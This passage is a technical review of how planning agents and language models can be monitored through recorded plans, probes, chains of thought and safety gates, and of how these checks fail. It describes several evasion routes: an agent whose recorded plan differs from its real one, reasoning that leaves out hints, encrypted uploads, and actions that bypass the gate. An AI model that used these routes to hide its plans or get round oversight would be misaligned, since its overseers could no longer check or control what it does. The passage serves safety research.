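Thinker's record lists the moves that the agent tried in its rollouts, but a separate output of its network picks the real move, which may not appear in any of them. In practice, most real moves were the ones with the highest return or the most visits in the record. The highest return was the strongest predictor of the real move, but it did not determine it.

The record also contains plans that the agent has rejected. Thinker agents often reset just after imagining a box in a position it can't be recovered from. A check that blocked the agent whenever its record contained an accident would penalise it for looking ahead and avoiding one. The record doesn't mark which rollout the agent will follow, so the judge has to work that out.

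An agent may also stop relying on its world model. According to *Thinker*, it can learn to "ignore the model if planning is not beneficial". On Atari games, a policy that learned to imitate the agent's moves without searching had a median score of 160% of human level, compared with 261% for the full agent. Much competent behaviour therefore doesn't need a search, and a reader would learn little about the reasons for it from a record of imagined steps.

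Memory makes the record less complete. In Thinker, a plan of five real moves spans 100 steps, so the designers gave the agent a network that carries information from one step to the next. This lets the agent compare rollouts in its own way and keep the result in its activations, which the record doesn't show. The agent may also choose a move for a reason carried over from an earlier stage.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that a designer could make the record more informative by leaving out the memory. Removing it did not noticeably hurt performance as long as the agent still received the summary of its rollouts, and it cut training time from seven days to three. This would only partly solve the problem, because the network would still do its own computation between input and output, and its input includes over 9,000 numbers from the world model's hidden state at every step.

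Adding a gate during training could make the record less reliable. Thinker trains imaginary and real moves on the same reward. If a gate blocked moves based on the record, and each block reduced the agent's reward, training would favour records that pass. The agent could produce such records by acting more safely, or by no longer imagining the part that led to the block. Chung and colleagues did not test this.

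### Predicting five moves from a plan

In a 2024 study, Chung and colleagues measured how well an agent's inner state predicts its behaviour. They compared three types of agent. Explicit planners try out actions in a world model. Implicit planners have no world model or search procedure but behave as though they plan, for example by solving more puzzles when given more computing time. Non-planning agents neither try out actions in a world model nor behave as though they plan.

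| Agent | Type | Inner state that the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planner | The rollout that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Explicit planner | All the rollouts and their summaries |
| DRC, a recurrent network that runs several times per move | Implicit planner | Hidden activations from each run |
| IMPALA, an image network that reacts directly | Non-planning | Activations of the last image-processing layer |

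The researchers trained three agents of each type and recorded their play. They then trained separate networks, the predictors, on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested them on another 10,000. Each predictor received the current board and the move the agent was about to make, and predicted the five moves after that. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

For MuZero, the accuracy of predicting all five moves correctly was 40% without the plan and 87% with it. If mistakes on the five moves were independent, that would be about 83% and 97% per move. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement.

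Hidden activations helped only moderately for DRC and IMPALA. The activations might contain a plan, or they might just be easier to learn from than a picture of the board. The second explanation fits IMPALA better, since it shows no sign of planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) later found plans in DRC, stored square by square.

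The MuZero in this test was easier to interpret than the original because Chung and colleagues gave it Thinker's world model and trained that model to reproduce the whole board. A value-equivalent model, such as the original MuZero's, would still produce a list of planned moves, but its predicted states might not show how those moves affect the boxes.

Even though the boards were readable, the predictor had to learn how plans relate to actions from thousands of examples of the agent's past behaviour. Checking a new agent by reading its plans would require similar data, or a design that forces the agent to follow its plan.

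### Running the agent in a simulation

Chung and colleagues also tried the approach behind policy-conditioned checks. They ran the DRC and IMPALA agents for five steps in a learned world model and gave the rollout to the predictor. These predictions were even better than those from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was nearly perfect, and both the model and the agents were deterministic, so a single simulated run almost reproduced the real future.

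They did not simulate the explicit planners. An agent is harder to simulate when it plans ahead. MuZero searches before every move, so each simulated move would need its own search from a predicted board. Forecasting five moves would require the world model to stay accurate for ten steps instead of five, and would take about 500 more search steps, because this MuZero used 100 per move.

To find out how much the predictions depend on a good world model, the researchers degraded it in three ways:

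- They made the model much smaller. In one example, it predicted that the agent would push a box through a wall.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with no move at all. The model could not represent this randomness, and the agent gradually faded from its predicted images.
- They displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position. The model's predictions then left the agent out entirely.

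Accuracy on the next five moves generally fell less with the plan-reading approach than with simulation. Chung and colleagues suggest that a search can still find the right moves when its predicted boards are slightly wrong. But a simulated policy has to react to those boards, which may be unlike anything in its training.

This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers trained only one agent of each type for each degraded setting. They also never compared plan reading with simulation on the same agent, so some of the difference may come from the agents rather than the methods. It still makes sense for a gate that uses simulation to check for unfamiliar predicted states, because its predictions of both the environment and the agent may be wrong there.

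### The blue tile

An observer can know an agent's next moves without knowing what they will cause. To test event prediction, Chung and colleagues colored one random empty square blue in each puzzle. The blue square had no effect on the game and earned no reward. The predictor had to forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

The plans of MuZero and Thinker made these predictions much better, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help. The researchers suggest that an agent may leave the tile out of its internal representation because the tile is irrelevant to reward. This fits the result of a follow-up test, in which adding activations from IMPALA's earlier layers improved the predictions slightly, probably because those layers still encode the tile's position.

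The explanation may be incomplete, though, because the predictor also received the current board, which showed the blue tile. It could in principle have combined the tile's position with any information about the agent's route in the activations. The activations may have contained too little about the route, or the predictor may not have learned to combine that information with the tile's position.

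Many side effects are like the blue tile. For example, if a delivery robot loses no reward by driving over a toy, a monitor that reads only the robot's activations could predict its route but still fail to detect the toy in its way.

The explicit planners did better because the designers had trained their world models to reproduce the whole board, including features with no effect on reward. This training did not reduce the agents' performance, but it does require enough model capacity. In one example, the blue tile disappeared from the smaller model's predicted boards. The researchers also knew which event they wanted to predict and had labelled examples of it, which designers won't have for a side effect they haven't thought of.

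### The remaining 13%

The plan-based predictor got at least one of MuZero's next five moves wrong 13% of the time. The study does not sort these mistakes by cause. Some probably occurred because MuZero searches again at every step and can change its plan, for example by switching which of two boxes it pushes first. Others may come from errors in the world model or from training the predictor on too little data.

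The researchers trained the predictors after the MuZero agents, so nothing in the agents' training rewarded them for misleading a reader. The 87% figure therefore measures how well a plan predicts the actions of an agent with no incentive to conceal them.

Whether the 13% matters also depends on how the gate works. A gate that runs at every step can block any action that departs from the recorded plan and carry out the rest of that plan, which it has already checked. The recorded plan then only has to be a workable fallback and doesn't have to match what the agent does next.

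A change of plan is more serious if the gate only gives a warning, or if it approves several actions at once. Someone who approves a five-step plan and then stops watching needs the agent to follow all five steps.

### Does the record guide the action?

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly extends these questions to newer agents rather than repeating the five-move test. The closest extension, *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), describes Agima, a single model that proposes moves and draws a picture of the board it expects after each one. Agima carries out the moves in its chosen plan before it receives another real picture. The design doesn't let it depart from the plan during that time, so anyone reading the plan knows exactly which moves come next.

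The researchers trained Agima on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four, letting it see the real board only once every five moves. To test whether the agent's imagined pictures mattered, they replaced the pictures while it planned. The table shows the share of games the agent won in Sokoban and in a version of Pacman.

| Pictures used during planning | Sokoban | Pacman |
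|---|---|---|
| Agima's own predictions | 40% | 37% |
| Blank pictures | 1% | 0% |
| The last real picture, repeated | 0% | 0% |
| True pictures of each move's result | 43% | 81% |

Agima's plans clearly depend on the pictures. A separate version trained without any pictures solved 2% of the Sokoban puzzles, almost as few as the original solved with blank ones. The blank pictures may also have confused the original, which had always trained with real content, but that wouldn't explain the separate version's failure. In the last row, true pictures more than doubled the success rate in Pacman, so the predicted ones must often have been wrong or incomplete. This matters for safety because those errors could mislead a judge that relied on the predicted pictures, even though it knew every move in advance.

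Further training changed what Agima recorded. The researchers rewarded it only for solving puzzles and did not tell it how to plan. Before this training, 32% of the agent's second plans followed a failed first plan. Afterwards, all of them did, because the agent had learned to stop planning once it found a plan that seemed to work. This saves effort, but the record no longer shows alternatives to that plan, so a check tuned to the earlier records would need new tests.

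Evidence from robots is more varied. A world-action model predicts video of the near future together with the robot's movements. *GreenWAM* (2026) compares such predictions with what the camera later showed. In one failed task, the model correctly predicted that the robot would leave the blocks in the wrong order, so a judge could have caught the mistake in advance. In another, the predicted video did not match what happened.

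A picture of the future may also come too late to explain the action. *GlanceWAM* (2026) points out that some designs choose the movements first and then generate the picture from them. Such a picture can still be a useful forecast, but it doesn't show why the robot chose those movements. Other designs generate no picture when the robot acts. *Fast-WAM* (2026), for example, trains a robot model to predict video but skips the prediction during action to save time. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) says it is still contested whether robots need to generate a future while they act. If they don't, designers who want speed will have a reason to remove the record that a plan-reading check needs.

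In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), the agent decides at each step how far to look ahead, and it can choose zero. So an empty record shows only that the agent did not use its world model on that step. A gate could run its own forecast in such cases.

Designers can test whether a written plan affects what a robot does. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) uses two such tests on a robot model that outputs waypoints, the planned positions along the robot's path. The first changes a waypoint and compares the effect on the robot's movement with chance variation. The second erases the plan and measures the change in success rate. According to the paper, a plausible waypoint may have almost no effect on the movement, and neither test is conclusive by itself.

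*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the written reasoning to be the only route from what the robot observes to what it does. If a driving model met this standard, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in its reasoning would make the car turn right. Testing for this requires controlled changes to the reasoning, and the paper describes training for it directly as generally impractical. A check that reads the plan can catch everything that influences an action only if the model meets this standard, and a high accuracy score doesn't show that it does.

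A simpler test is whether the imagined states match the planned actions. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) found that this agreement was higher in successful robot runs than in failed ones across many tasks. But agreement was also high in some failed runs where hardly anything moved, because the future was easy to predict. Agreement is therefore a poor test for harm from doing nothing, such as leaving a pan on a hotplate.

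### Why ordinary accuracy does not settle rare harm

Chung and colleagues tested their predictors on ordinary play. Suppose an agent takes a seriously harmful action once in 10,000 moves. A test of 10,000 moves would contain one harmful action on average, and a predictor that missed every harmful action would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless moves would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful move.

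More data of the same kind may not help if the harmful case arises in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that always chooses the action its internal world model rates best. They assume the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment. They show that an observer who has seen all of the agent's behaviour in that environment may still be unable to predict its choice in a different one.

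Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and some new patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different internal models fit everything the observer has seen. Working through the paper's equations gives these success rates:

| Situation | Model A: first treatment | Model A: second treatment | Model B: first treatment | Model B: second treatment |
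|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients seen in training | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Patients whose blood pressure is fixed | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model prefers the second treatment in training, but an AI with model B switches to the first for the new patients. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict whether it will switch. Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. This condition is more likely to hold if the new situation was common in training.

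A recorded plan gives an observer more information than behaviour alone, so this result doesn't show that plan reading must fail. If the medical AI wrote down the outcomes it expected for a new patient, the observer could see which treatment it favoured. But the observer would have to judge whether to trust the record by how well past records matched past actions, and that evidence also comes from familiar situations. An agent that follows its recorded plan in thousands of ordinary puzzles might not follow it when the record would lead the observer to block its action.

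Researchers can test harmful cases more directly by provoking them than by predicting an agent's ordinary moves. *The Agent Knew* (2026) trains a gate on the internal activations of language-model agents just before they act. The training examples include unauthorised actions and matched cases in which the same action was authorised, so the gate can't succeed by recognising the type of action alone. The researchers set the threshold so that the gate would wrongly flag 10% of the authorised critical actions in their development data. However, the gate can learn only from violations that the researchers managed to produce.

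## Planning that leaves no readable record

Thinker and MuZero leave a record of the moves they try out, but a network can also plan entirely within its activations. The best-studied case is DRC, the Sokoban agent. Chung and colleagues found that its activations helped only moderately in predicting its next five moves.

### A Sokoban agent with no world model

Arthur Guez and co-workers introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) in 2019. It has no world model, and its training only rewards it for playing well. The most studied version has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board. Before each move, it runs all three layers three times, in passes called ticks. It keeps the numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier work.

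DRC performs better when given extra computing time, which suggests that it plans, but a large set of learned habits could also explain the improvement. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

### Reading the plan square by square

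They began by guessing what a plan in Sokoban would contain. For each square, one concept gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so they are known only after the game ends.

They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, the probe gives each possible answer $k$ the score

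$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, a probe has only 160 weights. A more powerful classifier might solve the puzzle itself, and its success would then show nothing about the agent. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so DRC stores its plan for each square at that square.

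The decoded directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, the agent first plans a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers added a wall in the middle of a game, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan sometimes stayed the same.

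In another test, the obvious first push blocks a corridor with a second box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these puzzles without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three idle steps to solve that many when it was 14 squares long. During those steps, the decoded plan grew backward from the far end to the entrance, and the agent then changed its first push.

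### Rewriting the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates for 200 puzzles of each kind, with random weights as a control.

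| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan therefore helps determine what the agent does. But the puzzles were simple, and the researchers made the 200 of each kind by rotating and mirroring 25 handmade layouts.

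### Box moves fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard puzzles that require long plans. They scored their probes by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The box-direction probe scored 86.4 and the agent-direction probe 72.3. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This range is much longer than the five moves in the test by Chung and colleagues, but the prediction is also easier, because the box probe gives only the direction of the next push from each square, not when the push will happen or how the agent will walk between boxes.

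Interventions were less reliable on these puzzles. Changing a box's planned direction changed the actual push to match in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if any one of the three alternative directions counted as a success. For the agent's directions, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The second probe therefore predicted the agent's path fairly well but captured little of what caused it.

The plan also takes time to form, so Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each game out of their probe data, although a bad push in those steps can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start, which slightly reduces its reward. During these circles, the accuracy of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at other times. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about three-quarters of the early circles. A monitor that reads the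 plan before the first move may therefore find it unfinished.

### How the network builds its plan

In a second study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan can be read without probes. The three layers contain 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers repeatedly erased the stored contents of these 59 path channels, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37.

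The planning procedure consists of four operations:

1. The network places high numbers next to boxes, targets and the agent, which start short pieces of path.
2. Its weights copy a high number from one square to the next along the direction of travel. Other weights extend paths backward from the targets.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so another path can form.
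4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The second operation encodes where a move leads, so the network has learned part of a world model that nobody designed into it.

The numbers also work somewhat like a value estimate, because promising paths grow stronger and dead ends weaker. But they don't match the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for each step, because they don't depend on a path's length. The agent usually prefers short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch benign. Still, someone who watched the agent take short routes might wrongly conclude that its value estimate includes the penalty for each step.

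The 2025 study also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks something. In 2024 the researchers trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it failed. Partly for that reason, they concluded with low confidence that DRC does not compare plans by value. The 2025 study found competing paths and a signal resembling value in the same network, in channels that the probe had not identified.

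### What the researchers had to know first

Both teams had to decide what to look for before they could train a probe. Sokoban makes this unusually easy, because everything that matters happens on a square and DRC's activations have the same layout as the board. Like the blue-tile predictor, the probes need labelled examples, which here came from thousands of ordinary games.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels, but even in a network this small, they could not explain 21 of them. The language model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 520,000 times as many as this network's 1.29 million.

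The findings extend beyond a single network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other DRC networks that they trained independently. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of a different type and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### What written reasoning leaves out

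A language model's chain of thought may omit something that affected the answer, even though it looks easier to monitor because it is text. Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

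In one such test, by Chen et al. in 2025 (not the SafePred team), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models trained through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a monitor that reads only the answers would miss most of them.

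These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young cites a comparison of three scoring methods on the same 10,276 cases, in which the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results may therefore reflect the scoring as well as the models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can omit a hint that influenced it and still be faithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option C more carefully and find a sound argument for it. The text would then contain the argument that settled the answer and omit only what prompted it. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint didn't influence its reasoning.

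For a safety check, the text only has to reveal the reasoning behind harmful actions. Multiple-choice questions test this only indirectly, because a model can often answer them with little written reasoning but may have difficulty working out a long sequence of actions without writing something down.

### Reasoning between the words

A language model writes one token at a time, and all the computation between two tokens happens in its activations. If it can do more computation between tokens, it may need to write out fewer reasoning steps. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. Recurrent depth means running the same layers several times before producing the next token, much as DRC does before each move.

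The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. Reusing layers adds hidden computation, but so does making a model larger. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the longest chain of hidden steps in Astra is not much longer than in GPT-4. The essay still calls the design a step towards more opaque reasoning, but says the important question is how large that step is.

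OpenAI also measured the effect on monitoring directly, although its measurements don't separate the architecture from other changes in the model. Its *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

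OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, acting as a monitor, answered a question about each run, such as whether a hint had affected Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task.

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
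| Actions and final answers only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in three sets of tests but not in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared independent of that opinion. Similar omissions occurred in the hint experiments.

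A model may write a short chain of thought without trying to conceal anything. OpenAI attributes Astra's short chains of thought to the model having less tendency, and less need, to write out its reasoning. If that is right, models could write out less of their reasoning as they become more capable. For now the text remains useful, since monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions.

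OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitoring in some tests, and it sometimes succeeded. These tests measured Astra's ability to evade monitoring when asked, not its tendency to do so. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text and suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

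### Words that a model does not write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that reads some of a language model's activations as words. They call it the Jacobian lens. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations in layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be those in the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers measured how small changes in the first affect the second and averaged the results over positions and 1,000 texts:

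$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to a single text.

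When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that a model that could not use these representations still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. This is evidence that the model reasons with them, much as the interventions on DRC showed that its plans affect its moves.

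The lens scores the whole vocabulary, so researchers do not have to choose a few concepts in advance, which was one of the main limits of the Sokoban probes. But the basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

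Its output is also less specific than a decoded Sokoban plan. The word "secretly" could alert a monitor that something is wrong, but the monitor could not tell from it which command the agent will run next or what that command will do. The DRC probes recovered whole routes, but in a game where the researchers already knew what a route looks like.

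## What a check can guarantee when the plan is hidden

Probes and chains of thought reveal parts of an agent's plan, but they don't reliably reveal all of it. How well a check works without the full plan depends on what information about the agent it requires. Plan-reading and policy-conditioned checks require knowing what the agent will do next, either from its record or from a simulated copy. Recoverability and all-continuations checks don't, but a recoverability check requires a gate before every later action, and an all-continuations check requires a complete list of what the agent could do.

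### A guarantee for every policy

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields work for any agent policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for safety filters, and the proof shows why the plan doesn't matter.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of harmless states in which the system can be kept forever, the counterpart of a shield's winning region. In a state in $\Omega^*$, an action is safe if every state that could follow it is also in $\Omega^*$. The filter passes safe actions unchanged and replaces any other action with a safe one. The guarantee is then

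$$s_0 \in \Omega^* \;\Rightarrow\; s_t \in \Omega^* \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every policy } \pi$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. If the system is in $\Omega^*$ now, the filter's output is safe whatever the agent proposes, so the next state is in $\Omega^*$ too. The same argument applies at every later step. It never mentions how the agent chose its proposal. The agent could use a hidden search, toss a coin or know exactly how the filter works.

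Developers can therefore retrain or replace an agent without computing a new filter, as long as the new agent can't do anything the old model left out.

The guarantee holds only if the model and the constraint are sound and the gate controls every later action. The system must also start in the safe set, and Oh and colleagues assume that the environment's rules do not change over time. A software update on the agent's computer could break that assumption. Hiding a plan does not violate any of these conditions, but a capable agent could search for a case in which one of them fails.

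### When every action passes the gate

Suppose an agent works with a company's customer records. In state A, the records are in a secure database. The action "prepare" copies them to a shared folder, which leads to state B. In B, "finish" sends the copy to an outsider, which is the harm, and "undo" deletes the copy and returns to A. "Prepare" also has legitimate uses, for example when another program needs the copy for an hour. The agent's real plan is "prepare, finish", but its workspace shows "prepare, undo".

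If the gate checks every action and the model is correct, the hidden plan does no damage. A recoverability check allows "prepare" because "undo" would still be available. When the agent proposes "finish", the check predicts the harm and blocks the action, and the fallback deletes the copy.

The plan-reading check also prevents the harm. It misjudges "prepare" because of the false record, but it can predict what "finish" does without a record once the agent proposes it. The same is true of the policy-conditioned check. Both checks work here because the agent can still turn back from B. If it couldn't, a plan-reading check whose record stopped at "prepare" would detect the danger too late.

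The all-continuations check blocks "prepare" because "finish" could follow. This prevents the harm but also stops every legitimate job that needs the folder. Blocking "prepare" adds no protection here, since the gate would have blocked "finish" anyway.

### When one action bypasses the gate

Suppose the agent can send the folder's contents without passing the gate, for example through a script already running on another computer. Then "prepare" is the last step the gate can block to prevent the harm.

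The plan-reading check allows "prepare" because the recorded plan is harmless. SafePred, which also reads the agent's plan, could make the same mistake with a malicious agent. The recoverability check also allows "prepare" because "undo" exists, but the agent doesn't have to choose it.

The policy-conditioned check puts a copy of the agent in a simulated state B. If the copy chooses "finish", the gate blocks "prepare". If the copy chooses "undo" but the real agent chooses "finish", the gate allows the harm. The simulation also has to include the script, or the copy can't use it. Only the all-continuations check is certain to block "prepare" whatever the agent does in a simulation.

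Control theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s as supervisory control. A supervisor can disable controllable events, but *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) states that it may never disable uncontrollable ones. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) calls a specification controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the system outside it. The rule "never send the records to an outsider" is not controllable if the system may enter B, because "finish" can then break it. The supervisor therefore has to keep the system out of B.

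The same idea gives a better recoverability check. For each state $s$, let $U(s)$ be the actions that bypass the gate and $G(s)$ those that pass through it, including waiting. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$. The safe set $W$ is then the largest set of harmless states in which every state $s$ satisfies

$$f(s,u) \in W \text{ for all } u \in U(s) \quad \text{and} \quad f(s,g) \in W \text{ for some } g \in G(s)$$

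If "finish" bypasses the gate, B fails the first condition, so $W$ contains only A and the gate blocks "prepare". If "finish" passes through the gate, B meets both conditions because "undo" leads back to A. The gate then allows "prepare" and blocks "finish".

If no action bypasses the gate, this formula gives the ordinary recoverability check. If every action except waiting bypasses it, the formula gives the all-continuations check. Between these extremes, designers need to assume the worst only about actions the gate can't stop. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields can do this if the designers list those actions among the environment's possible moves. The designers don't need to see the plan, but they do need to know which actions bypass the gate.

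Other people may take some of those actions. The agent might ask a colleague to send the folder, and the colleague's email might not pass through the gate. Bajcsy and Fisac point to robust dynamic game theory as the main framework for such cases. It treats the person as another player, and the aim is to find a strategy that stays safe whatever that person does.

### Actions a gate can see but not stop

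A gate may also have partial control over an action. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish four kinds of action by what a monitor can do about them:

| Kind of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressible | Yes | No |
| Insertable | No | Yes |
| Observable | No | No |

If the gate can only observe "finish" but can insert "undo", it could allow "prepare" and then delete the copy before the agent sends it. The gate would have to act faster than the agent, and it might delete a copy that a legitimate job still needs.

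Khoury and Hallé also cite an example that shows the limits of what a gate can learn from a trial run. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to have sent it. A sandbox can test a command that deletes files, but it can't show how a real person would answer a message.

Even full control over actions is not enough if the gate can't recognise a harmful one. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a safeguard can decide only from what it observes. If the agent encrypts the records before uploading them, the gate may detect the upload but be unable to tell whether it contains customer data. It then has to either allow both harmless and harmful uploads or block both.

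The paper also notes that the rule a safeguard enforces governs which actions it authorises but does not guarantee the state of the world. The gate's log could therefore show that the gate correctly judged every action it received, even though the records left the company by another route.

### When the harm is missing from the model

Suppose every action goes through the gate again, but the model wrongly lists the outside recipient as part of the company. "Finish" then looks like an ordinary internal transfer.

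None of the four checks blocks it. The plan-reading check would approve the plan even if the record showed every step. The policy-conditioned check might correctly predict that the agent will choose "finish", but it would classify the result as harmless. The recoverability and all-continuations checks would find no harmful state. This does not contradict the proof by Oh and colleagues, because the proof requires a sound model.

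A visible plan could still help in another way, because the agent may have information that the check's model lacks, such as who the recipient is. If the agent's notes included this, a reader could discover the mistake. Reading the plan can therefore provide extra warnings, but not a guarantee. A reader can conclude little from notes that don't mention the recipient, because the agent may have left that out.

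### What the guarantee costs

A perfect recoverability filter intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that if an agent learns an optimal policy with such a filter in place, and keeps the filter afterwards, it earns as much reward as the best policy that always stays safe. In their experiments on Safety Gymnasium tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

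Most filters identify only part of the largest safe set, so they block some safe actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a known escape manoeuvre. In one simulation, a robot must travel along a narrow corridor to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passes through at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot can avoid it by retreating into a side pocket. In another, a car drives along a clear lane beside an occupied one, and its escape manoeuvre is to change to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five runs.

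| Filter | Steps that kept the robot's own controller | Robot reached the goal | Steps that kept the car's own controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket and made the car change lanes unnecessarily. Model predictive shielding checks whether the escape would work after one more step of the machine's own controller. The gatekeeper filter simulates that controller for longer, up to 10 seconds in the corridor, and checks whether the escape would work at any moment in that time. It can therefore approve a move even if the robot couldn't retreat immediately afterward, as long as the controller would soon take it somewhere safe.

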